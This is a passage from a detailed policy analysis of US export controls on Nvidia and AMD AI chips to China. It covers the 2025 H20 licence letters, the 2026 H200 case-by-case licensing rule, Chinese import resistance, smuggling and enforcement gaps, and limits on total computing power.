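By early 2025 the H20's strength was harder to overlook, because DeepSeek's models had drawn attention to Chinese AI and demand for chips to run such models was growing. In early April, The Information reported that Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in three months.

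The outcome was hard to predict even days before Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement. Data Center Dynamics noted that press reports at that point said the Trump administration would not restrict the H20. The reports came after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club.

### The April 2025 letters

Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement on 15 April in its *Form 8-K* (2025), which American listed companies file to report major events. The government had told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and the other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies headquartered there. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Officials said they were concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese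 supercomputer or divert them to one. On 14 April they told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

AMD (2025) reported a similar requirement for its MI308 data-centre chips and said it expected to apply for licences but had no assurance of getting them. This was at least the second time in about a year that officials had told AMD that a chip for China needed a licence.

The only numerical thresholds came from Intel's case. The Financial Times reported that Intel had told Chinese customers it would need a licence for chips with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, input-output bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700.

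The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the memory limit. Its links and its connection to the server together carry about 1,028 gigabytes per second, just under the input-output limit. The L20 has a memory bandwidth of 864 gigabytes per second and no NVLink, and the L2 is slower still, so both stay under all three limits. Nvidia had designed all three chips around the published limits, but the letters stopped only the H20, which has much faster memory.

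In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia was preparing the RTX6000D for Chinese customers, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second. BIS had not published a limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia evidently knew of one and designed the chip to fall just below it.

### The law behind an "is informed" letter

The letters are named after the wording of the EAR, under which a company needs a licence if BIS "informs" it of a particular risk. Several sections of part 744, which covers dangerous uses and buyers, give BIS this power. Under section 744.23, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its goods are for a Chinese supercomputer, among other uses. BIS can also require one where it sees an unacceptable risk of such a use or of diversion to it. BIS may give the notice orally if it confirms it in writing within two working days. Nvidia's filing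 does not name a provision, but the reason it reports matches section 744.23.

The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. Nvidia lists the H20 at 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,500 of them in that space would qualify. Large Chinese cloud companies could easily buy that many.

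There was some evidence that H20s were already being used in breach of the supercomputer rule. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity, quotes a policy group that accused Tencent of installing H20s at a site where it trained a large model, very likely in violation of the rule. The group also thought DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably broke the same rule. If the group was right, many of the sales should already have needed licences, and the letter spared officials from having to prove what each seller knew.

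The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the bureau's decisions from the usual requirement to invite public comment and from most ordinary court review, so a company has few ways to challenge a letter.

Critics object that BIS does not publish the letters. Nvidia and AMD disclosed theirs because investors needed to know about the losses, but a private company might not. A start-up designing a chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,500 gigabytes per second could learn from the press that Intel needed a licence for such a chip. Nvidia's description would not cover that chip on memory bandwidth alone, because the H20 has 4,000 gigabytes per second. Without the texts, outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia and Intel received different limits or described the same ones differently.

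A letter also binds only the company that receives it, so competitors can face different rules. BIS reduced this problem in April by writing to three large American suppliers at about the same time. But Nvidia's letter would not have bound a distributor that already owned H20s or another maker with a similar chip, though either would still have needed a licence if it knew the chips were for a supercomputer.

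BIS has usually replaced earlier letters with published rules. The August 2022 restrictions on Nvidia and AMD preceded the first AI chip limit by about six weeks. Nvidia (2026) says the government told it in July 2023 that it needed a licence to sell some A100 and H100 products to certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East. The October 2023 rule then set wider requirements covering many of those countries. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia still described the H20 requirement only as something the government had told it about.

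### What the letters cost

Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and orders it could not cancel. Nvidia (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion, and $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the same quarter before the letter. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the charge was lower than expected because the company could reuse some materials. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales the next quarter.

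In the following quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s from this stock to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge. The chips still had value outside the restricted market, but far less than Nvidia had planned to earn from them.

AMD lost less money, but more relative to its size. Its charge was about $800 million, and AMD (2025) reported an operating loss of $134 million for the quarter. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $670 million. AMD estimated that the licence requirement would reduce its 2025 revenue by about $1.5 billion (Counterpoint Research, 2025).

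### Reversal, revenue share and Chinese resistance

On 14 July 2025, three months after the letter, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government had assured it of licences. AMD said it expected to resume sales of the MI308. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology. He also linked the decision to negotiations over rare-earth magnets, for which American manufacturers depend heavily on China.

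The government began granting the licences in August. Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reported that President Trump had confirmed Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the licensed sales. AMD agreed to the same terms. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected the payment but had published no regulation requiring it.

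The legal basis for such a payment was doubtful. The 2018 act forbids BIS from charging a fee to process a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. The constitutional argument is weaker for chips made in Taiwan that never enter the United States, but the ban on fees applies wherever a chip is made.

The August licences had produced only about $60 million in H20 revenue, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for the year to January 2026. The US government's 15 per cent share of that would be $9 million. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had hidden vulnerabilities, attributed the suspicion to American bills that would require tracking features in exported chips,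 and said that the Chinese government's questions had discouraged customers.

In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products to comply with American controls. The regulator said this broke the terms on which it had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. The Financial Times reported that month that China's internet regulator had also told large companies to stop buying Nvidia's RTX6000D.

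Nvidia reported in August 2026 that Chinese government restrictions had left it unable to sell its H20 inventory. The United States still allowed sales of the chip to vetted Chinese companies in November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. But Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping any licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H20 and the faster H200. The family had brought in $2.4 billion from China in the previous quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not divided that figure by chip or explained the halt. Most of the revenue probably came from the H200, since Nvidia had already reported that it could not sell its H20 stock.

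### Could Nvidia have seen it coming?

The H20 is the hardest test so far of whether a seller can rely on a published limit. Nvidia had good reason to rely on this one, because BIS had set the bottom of the notification range only weeks before the chip's specifications became public. BIS had also created a procedure for chips it wanted to review before export. The H20 fell outside that procedure, so Nvidia had no 25-day review in which to learn that officials objected.

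Chip makers also have to commit money early. Nvidia's lead times have exceeded twelve months for some products, and it cannot cancel some of its component orders. In its August 2026 report, Nvidia argued that export controls make American chips riskier to invest in, because a product may become subject to new controls by the time it is ready for sale. It added that foreign competitors face less of this risk and may therefore attract the investment.

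But Nvidia had been warned. BIS had always had the power to send such letters and had used it on Nvidia in 2022 and 2023. It had banned the A800 and H800 less than a year after Nvidia introduced them. Raimondo had then named Nvidia when she threatened to control the next redesign. A cautious company would have expected to sell the H20 only for a limited time.

Officials did not say in those warnings which chip they would stop, or when. Nvidia had designed the L20 and L2 around the same limits as the H20, but the April letters did not cover them. A company that took Raimondo literally would have cancelled all three chips, including two it could have kept selling. Companies waiting for a published figure on memory bandwidth still did not have one in April 2025.

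Nvidia probably profited from the H20 overall, because its sales in about ten weeks of early 2025 roughly equalled the charge and it had already been selling the chip for a year. So the uncertainty did not make the project a mistake for Nvidia, but it might deter a smaller company that could not absorb the loss of its final batches.

The government's best argument for acting without warning is that Chinese companies could have bought heavily while BIS took comments on a proposed memory limit. The reported $16 billion of orders suggests they would have. Officials may also have needed time to see how much demand for running models would grow.

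That argument justifies acting without notice in April 2025, but it does not explain why officials waited so long. The H20's memory bandwidth was public in November 2023. If officials had sent the letter that December, Nvidia would have had samples but little stock and would have lost mostly design work, and China would have received hardly any of the chips. Waiting sixteen more months allowed large sales and then imposed a heavier loss on Nvidia, which had by then paid for its stock.

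The reversal weakened the security argument further, because Lutnick defended the resumption mainly by citing the H20's modest rank and the trade talks, and officials then attached a charge to the sales. A licence requirement can be consistent with later approvals, since officials may decide that some buyers present little risk, and the August licences did cover only certain customers. But the chip had not changed between April and July, so a seller trying to predict the decision would have learned more from the state of relations with China than from the H20's specifications.

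BIS could have acted as quickly but more predictably by sending the letters on 9 April and publishing the bandwidth figures the same day. Buyers would have had no time to stockpile, and other chip makers would have known the limit without relying on a newspaper's account of Intel's customers.

### Did the 2023 rule cover the relevant chips?

Aarne and Petrie (2025) claim that the October 2023 definition covered the relevant chips and left buyers to rely on smuggling instead of legal workarounds. They use this as evidence that governments can define AI chips well enough for an international agreement. Their paper, *Part III* of a series on building safeguards into AI chips, was published in April 2025, the same month the government stopped the H20.

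The claim is strongest for training. The 2023 limits stopped sales of the A800 and H800, and the best chips China could still buy legally calculated far more slowly. Buyers would probably not have risked smuggling the faster chips if the H20 had been an equal substitute.

The claim is wrong for running models. Reuters reported in early 2024 that Nvidia's distributors were paying $12,000 to $15,000 for each H20. At those prices, $4.6 billion of sales would be roughly 310,000 to 380,000 chips. That many H20s equal about 46,000 to 57,000 H100s by TPP, but about 360,000 to 450,000 by memory bandwidth. Some of the H20s may have gone to buyers outside China, and some of the revenue may have come from other parts of the systems, but adjusting for this would not close the eightfold gap between the two measures.

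Chinese companies were buying H20s legally while others smuggled in faster chips. The same limits had allowed the legal sales and prompted the smuggling. The government evidently thought the definition was missing chips it should have covered, because it had to use letters to restrict the H20 and MI308.

Aarne and Petrie wrote that governments would have to monitor any such threshold and renegotiate it as the technology changed. The H20 supports that advice, because calculation speed was a reasonable basis for a limit meant to slow training but became a poor one as Chinese companies bought more chips to run models.

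## The H200 in 2026: case-by-case licences under a performance ceiling

On 8 December 2025, eight months after officials stopped the H20 by letter, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the H20's TPP, to approved customers in China. BIS turned the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but officials review the application case by case if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must also make promises about supply, testing and the buyer. Many of these promises concern what will happen inside China, so the H200 is the best available test of whether the United States can enforce a licence after the chips have left.

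### A ceiling drawn around two chips

The H200 combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory, so it has the H100's TPP of 15,824. Nvidia's datasheet advertises the higher speed with skipped zeros, 1,979 trillion operations per second. A web page that multiplies this figure by 16 gets about 31,700 and wrongly puts the H200 far above the ceiling. For AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS named in the rule, the datasheet gives 1,307 trillion operations per second without skipping:

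1,307 × 16 = 20,912

| Chip | TPP (ceiling 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB per second (ceiling 6,500) | Eligible on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | about 3,400 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,912 | 5,300 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | about 55,900 | 8,000 | No |

The B300's TPP comes from the ratio to the H20 that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated. The MI325X is 0.4 per cent below the TPP ceiling and 8 per cent below the bandwidth ceiling, while the H200 is about a quarter below both. Officials therefore seem to have fitted the ceilings to AMD's chip. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher also thought the rule seemed narrowly tailored to the MI325X and H200 (*BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

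The ceiling is more than four times the TPP of 4,800 at which a data-centre chip enters the upper tier. The A100 and H100, which BIS set out to keep from China in 2022, fall below it, as do the A800 and H800, which Nvidia built to replace them.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials still presume denial for chips that ship from another country, for resales inside China, and for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere. For example, they would review a request for H200s at a ByteDance site in Beijing case by case, but would presume denial for the same chips at a ByteDance site in Malaysia.

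### Conditions on the chip and the American market

An applicant has to tell BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It must also state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explain any change in specifications since launch.

Total exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50 per cent of what American customers have received for domestic use since the chip went on sale. If American customers have received a million H200s, up to 500,000 can be exported to China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security expresses this cap in units in its explanation and in TPP in the binding text, but for a single model the two give the same limit.

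A chip built only for China has no American sales, so its allowance is zero. BIS's summary of the rule also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule was published, although the binding text contains no such date. Even without one, a maker that wanted to sell China a new chip just under the 21,000 performance ceiling would first have to sell twice as many in the United States, where buyers can get faster ones. Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 to fit under published limits, but this ceiling gives it much less reason to do so again.

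The cap is also large. Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, citing The Washington Post, reports that BIS had approved 879,000 chips by May 2026, about 580,000 of them Nvidia's. If the rest were MI325Xs, AMD would need to have delivered about 600,000 MI325Xs to American customers before it could ship all the approved ones. Applicants must give BIS their delivery numbers, but neither company publishes them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the approvals fit the cap.

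The seller must also show that the exports will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, and will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This is easy to show for chips already in a warehouse but harder for new production, because the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use closely related manufacturing processes at the same foundry, TSMC. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, said in March that the company was restarting H200 production, which it had largely wound down to concentrate on Blackwell (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*, 2026).

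Nvidia could plausibly have used that capacity for Blackwell chips, and in November it was still reporting a backlog of demand for its newest products. But the rule allows for "normal lead times", so a company with a long order backlog can argue that no American order is late. To disprove this, officials would have to know what Nvidia would have made instead.

Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform no better than the application states. It can test a sample it selects from each batch. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the buyer or seller. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for the laboratory's clients until they find another.

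Officials can enforce the testing condition more easily than any other, because the evidence is in the United States before the chips leave. But there was little doubt about the chip's speed, since American companies have been using it for more than a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the tests as checks on security as well as performance, but the rule requires the laboratory to check only performance.

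### Promises about the buyer

The remaining conditions concern the Chinese company that receives the chips. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use. It must also confirm that nobody on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist, is a party to the sale or will have remote access. It must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers, and give BIS a list of intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries.

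If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant has to verify two further promises from the buyer. The first is not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any user the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. The second is not to give military or blacklisted parties remote access to anything trained on the chips.

Read literally, these promises conflict with how Chinese AI companies work. Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. If it trained such a model on licensed H200s, publishing the weights would transfer them to users the licence did not name. A public chatbot raises a similar problem, because a military researcher can open an account. BIS would have to either overlook such releases or ask companies to change their business to keep the licence.

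An applicant that provides neither the certification nor a commitment to file it before export faces a presumption of denial. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of what applicants certify, using any method it thinks appropriate.

### The 25 per cent charge

The January rule contains no fee, but it covers only exports from the United States and requires the laboratory to test the chips there. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States before it goes to China, and the US government collects a 25 per cent import duty when it arrives, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains.

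The duty has a sounder legal basis than the 15 per cent revenue share of 2025 because, in form, it taxes an import rather than an export or a licence application. If it had applied to all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026, it would have raised at most about $600 million.

The Chinese government was reportedly worried that chips routed through US territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

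### The refusal of the B30A

Before the H200 decision, Nvidia had tried to design a weaker chip for China, as it had with the H20. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company was developing the B30A, a chip for China based on Blackwell, the generation after the H200's. The B30A was to have about half the computing power of the B300, or a TPP of about 28,000. President Trump suggested that month that he might allow a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent. But in November, The Information reported that the White House had told other agencies it would not allow the B30A. Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers.

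The B30A would have calculated about three-quarters faster than the H200. If Nvidia had also halved the B300's memory bandwidth, the B30A would have had 4,000 gigabytes per second, a sixth less than the H200. It would therefore have been better for training but probably slower at answering a single user.

Under the January rule, the B30A would exceed the TPP ceiling by a third, and it would have no American sales to count towards the volume cap. Officials preferred to let China buy an older chip at full performance rather than a newer one that Nvidia had slowed down. This keeps Blackwell out of the country and gives Nvidia no reward for redesigning a chip to fit under a limit. The decision also came early enough to spare Nvidia most of the losses from a late refusal, since it had made samples but apparently had no large stock to write off.

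### From licences to a warehouse in Hong Kong

Officials from several departments began reviewing H200 applications in mid-December 2025, before BIS published the rule. Nvidia told Chinese clients that it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). On 24 February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia confirmed its first licence, for a small number of chips, later that month.

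The first licence therefore took about ten weeks, within the 90 days that the regulations allow for an ordinary application. Others took longer, and an Nvidia spokesman told The New York Times that the H200 review had lasted more than six months.

By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). Records that Congress released in November are consistent with that limit. Tencent had approval for 75,000 chips from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD, and Alibaba for 75,000 from Nvidia. In total, BIS had approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that sellers sought approval for.

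The approved chips have the same combined TPP as about 6.5 million H20s. They also number more than 400 times the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the licence entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far. According to several accounts, Chinese officials were holding back the deliveries. In December they had considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200. In January they allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s, but by May Chinese companies had pulled back from the deals after guidance from Beijing.

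China's main economic planning agency then began approving each purchase. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each in the summer, while most of the chips their American licences allowed had to stay outside the mainland, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The article compares these allocations to Washington's quantity caps.

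By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 on the mainland's unofficial market in late 2025, or roughly $37,500 per chip, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy only about 64,000 chips. Either most of the stockpile had not yet been counted as sales by late October, or the sources' figure is too high.

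China had largely refused deliveries of H200 chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them in November, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

For a seller, this adds a second government that could refuse the sale. Nvidia already had American licences when it restarted production, whereas under earlier export rules sellers learned too late whether Washington would allow a sale, but it still depended on Beijing. In the earlier invented example, a company that has already produced its chips profits on average only if the chance of refusal is below 46 per cent. If two governments each refuse one sale in three, independently of each other, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (2/3 × 2/3), or about 56 per cent.

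### Checking promises inside China

Under the 1998 computer rules, Commerce inspected only one of the 191 machines that reached China in the first year. The 879,000 chips approved by May 2026 would fill about 110,000 eight-chip servers. The promises attached to the chips are also harder to verify than a machine's location.

An inspector allowed into a data centre could count servers and compare serial numbers. To check the promises about customers, they would need to know who was logged in, whether that company was a front for a military institute, and where copies of a model had gone. That evidence is in the buyer's records, and China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. BIS can threaten to refuse future licences or put a buyer on the Entity List, but these threats matter less to a company that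 Beijing is already steering towards Chinese chips.

The bureau is also short of people. Kessler (2026) said in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his written testimony for the July hearing, that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more cases than they could handle. The enforcement unit had 299 positions, and only 25 of its officials worked overseas, covering every country and every controlled product. He asked Congress to raise its budget from $122 million to $301 million, which would allow 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. He also wanted 38 more people, mainly engineers, for technical assessments and licensing decisions.

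Kessler could point to a rise in penalties for export violations, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and to the bureau's $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over illegal shipments of chip-making equipment. In such cases BIS penalises sellers within reach of American law, sometimes years after the goods have left. These cases do not show that the bureau could detect a Chinese cloud company quietly renting H200s to an army laboratory.

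Officials therefore depend heavily on what the seller knows about its buyer, and the released records give some reason to doubt that knowledge. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application, according to *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) from the conservative news site RedState, so the rating could not have helped officials distinguish between buyers. In one application, Nvidia asked to sell 40,800 H200s to a Hong Kong company. RedState cites a New York Times investigation that connected the company's parent to relatives of a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for possible smuggling.

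The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) states that Nvidia also asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with sales. Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called two of the companies in the applications "fake", and Times reporters found their offices empty.

Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, gave closed-door interviews to lawmakers at the start of December. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang did not recall what checks the company had made on Megaspeed or how many chips it had sold there. The committee's Republican majority wrote that account, but its senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, also concluded that nobody had really been in charge of export compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export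 control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Huang's prepared Senate testimony described a team that worked to keep bad actors from obtaining its technology, and Nvidia's board had set up a committee on export compliance in November.

These problems became public partly because the government was issuing licences. The applications named the buyers, the quantities and the intermediaries, so reporters could visit the offices soon after the records came out. Nvidia's sales of the H20 before April 2025 left no such record.

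### Smuggling and the case for a fixed limit

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips. Diverted chips usually pass through intermediaries in third countries, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Until November 2026 companies in countries such as Singapore could buy the chips for their own data centres without a licence.

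Advanced chips also reached Chinese companies through Chinese-owned companies abroad. According to a Reuters source cited by Quartz (2026), hundreds of thousands of chips passed through a gap in American licensing over about a year. If that is right, Chinese companies obtained far more advanced chips this way than through the deliveries that officials called minimal.

A fixed limit with no exceptions makes a smuggled chip easier to recognise. The United States bars Blackwell chips from China unless it grants a special licence, so finding one there is strong evidence that somebody broke the rules. GSMinfo reports in *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США* (in Ukrainian) that Bloomberg found two Blackwell systems in a Shanghai data centre through companies' financial documents, which listed one of the systems as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan.

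In 2025, finding an H200 in China would have suggested smuggling. Once BIS began licensing the chips, an investigator needed the serial number, the licence and the name of the authorised user to tell a legal chip from a smuggled one. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, which would help, but customers don't have to use it and Nvidia has opposed making location checks compulsory. A country-level check also could not show which company in China was using the chip.

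The advantage is limited, though, because smugglers moved chips worth billions of dollars under the stricter rules too. Investigators know what to look for under a ban, but the ban does not give them more people in Singapore or Malaysia. It also does not stop legal sales of chips just below the limit. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

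Licensed sales could reduce smuggling by giving buyers a legal source, but this has barely been tested because few licensed chips have entered mainland China. By the end of October 2026, an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market there, about three times the price a year earlier, and a Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices suggest that American controls and Beijing's import limits together keep chips scarce, but the high prices also make smuggling more profitable.

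### The argument over the sales

Kessler defended the rule in January, arguing that controls should change with the technology and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Huang has long argued along similar lines that exports keep foreign customers dependent on American technology and pay for research. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wanted to leave the decision to the President and opposed a bill that would limit presidential discretion, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

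The case for dependence assumes that American chips will take sales from Chinese ones, which Beijing acted to prevent. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000, and wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for running models. China would get American chips for the work its own chips do worst, and Huawei would keep the rest of the market.

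In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, the company's founder told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and had received 16,000. If the transcript is accurate, H200s would add to China's training capacity instead of replacing domestic chips. But they would also do little to slow Huawei, which was already selling everything it could make.

In a letter described in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*, Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the sales, citing the Export Control Reform Act, which makes it American policy to restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. They noted that the Justice Department had recently called chips like the H200 "integral to modern military applications". The Star's *Trump administration faces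 backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the House committee in January that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation.

Outlook India quoted Chris McGuire, who used to work for the US government, as finding it "astonishing" that nearly a third of the approved chips were meant for firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Those companies, Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Tencent, account for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent. But RedState found that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD joined the list only in June, after the approvals. Tencent had been on it since January 2025, so officials knew the Pentagon's view when they approved its 150,000 chips. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List, and the January rule does not bar companies that appear only on the Pentagon's list.

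In July BIS also approved a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ZTE had pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. Officials could consider that history under case-by-case review, but it did not prevent approval.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, argued in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that even small sales carry a serious risk. Kessler had answered such concerns at the July hearing by pointing to the small number of shipments. He was right about the number, but Chinese import restrictions explain much of why it was low. BIS had already approved hundreds of thousands of chips, and if Beijing had let them all in, American officials would have had to rely on the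 buyers' promises for every one.

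## Limits on total computing power: the 2025 small-order exemption and the November 2026 data centre rule

The ceiling on the H200 applies to each chip separately, as the TPP limits of 2022 and 2023 did. Per-chip limits do not stop a buyer from making up for slow chips by getting more of them, as officials found with computer clusters in the late 1990s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32.4 million, which a buyer could also reach with enough H20s.

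A limit on total computing power applies to aggregate TPP, which applicants calculate by adding up the TPP of every chip, according to the licensing instructions that CustomsMobile reproduces. If a maker halves a chip's TPP, the buyer can have twice as many chips for the same total. Buyers therefore can't get around the limit by choosing slower chips, provided the rule counts those chips.

BIS has limited total computing power in two rules. The January 2025 rule limited how much a buyer or country could receive, and the November 2026 rule limited how much a data centre could rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

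### The small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the exceptions were meant for destinations that raised no national security concerns. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that could receive chips under the broadest exception, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

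Many other countries could each receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS could raise this limit by up to 100 per cent for a government that committed to protecting the chips.

The Low Processing Performance (LPP) exception covered small orders. Sellers could send up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year to any one ultimate consignee, the company that finally receives the goods, in as many shipments as they liked. In H100s, that is

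26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700

The exception covered exports and re-exports. Mondaq's summary does not list transfers within a country, and excluding them would have prevented a buyer from using the exception to pass chips to someone else in the same country.

A year's allowance was about five-sixths of the TPP of DeepSeek's cluster. The count restarted each January, so a buyer could have taken a full allowance in December and another a few weeks later, and had a larger cluster than DeepSeek's. Each recipient also had its own allowance, so twenty nominally separate companies could have bought 34,000 H100s a year between them. Even a seller with perfect records of its own shipments would have had to find out what its competitors had sold to the same customer.

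The exception was never tested. BIS wrote in its November 2026 rule, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Its text, however, stayed in the regulations. CustomsMobile's copy, checked on 26 August 2026, still included instructions for applicants on handling the national totals, and BIS did not remove LPP until 19 November.

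### From buying chips to renting them

By then officials were more worried about Chinese companies renting chips. A Chinese company needed a licence to put advanced chips in its own data centre in Malaysia but could rent time on the same chips from a Malaysian operator. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

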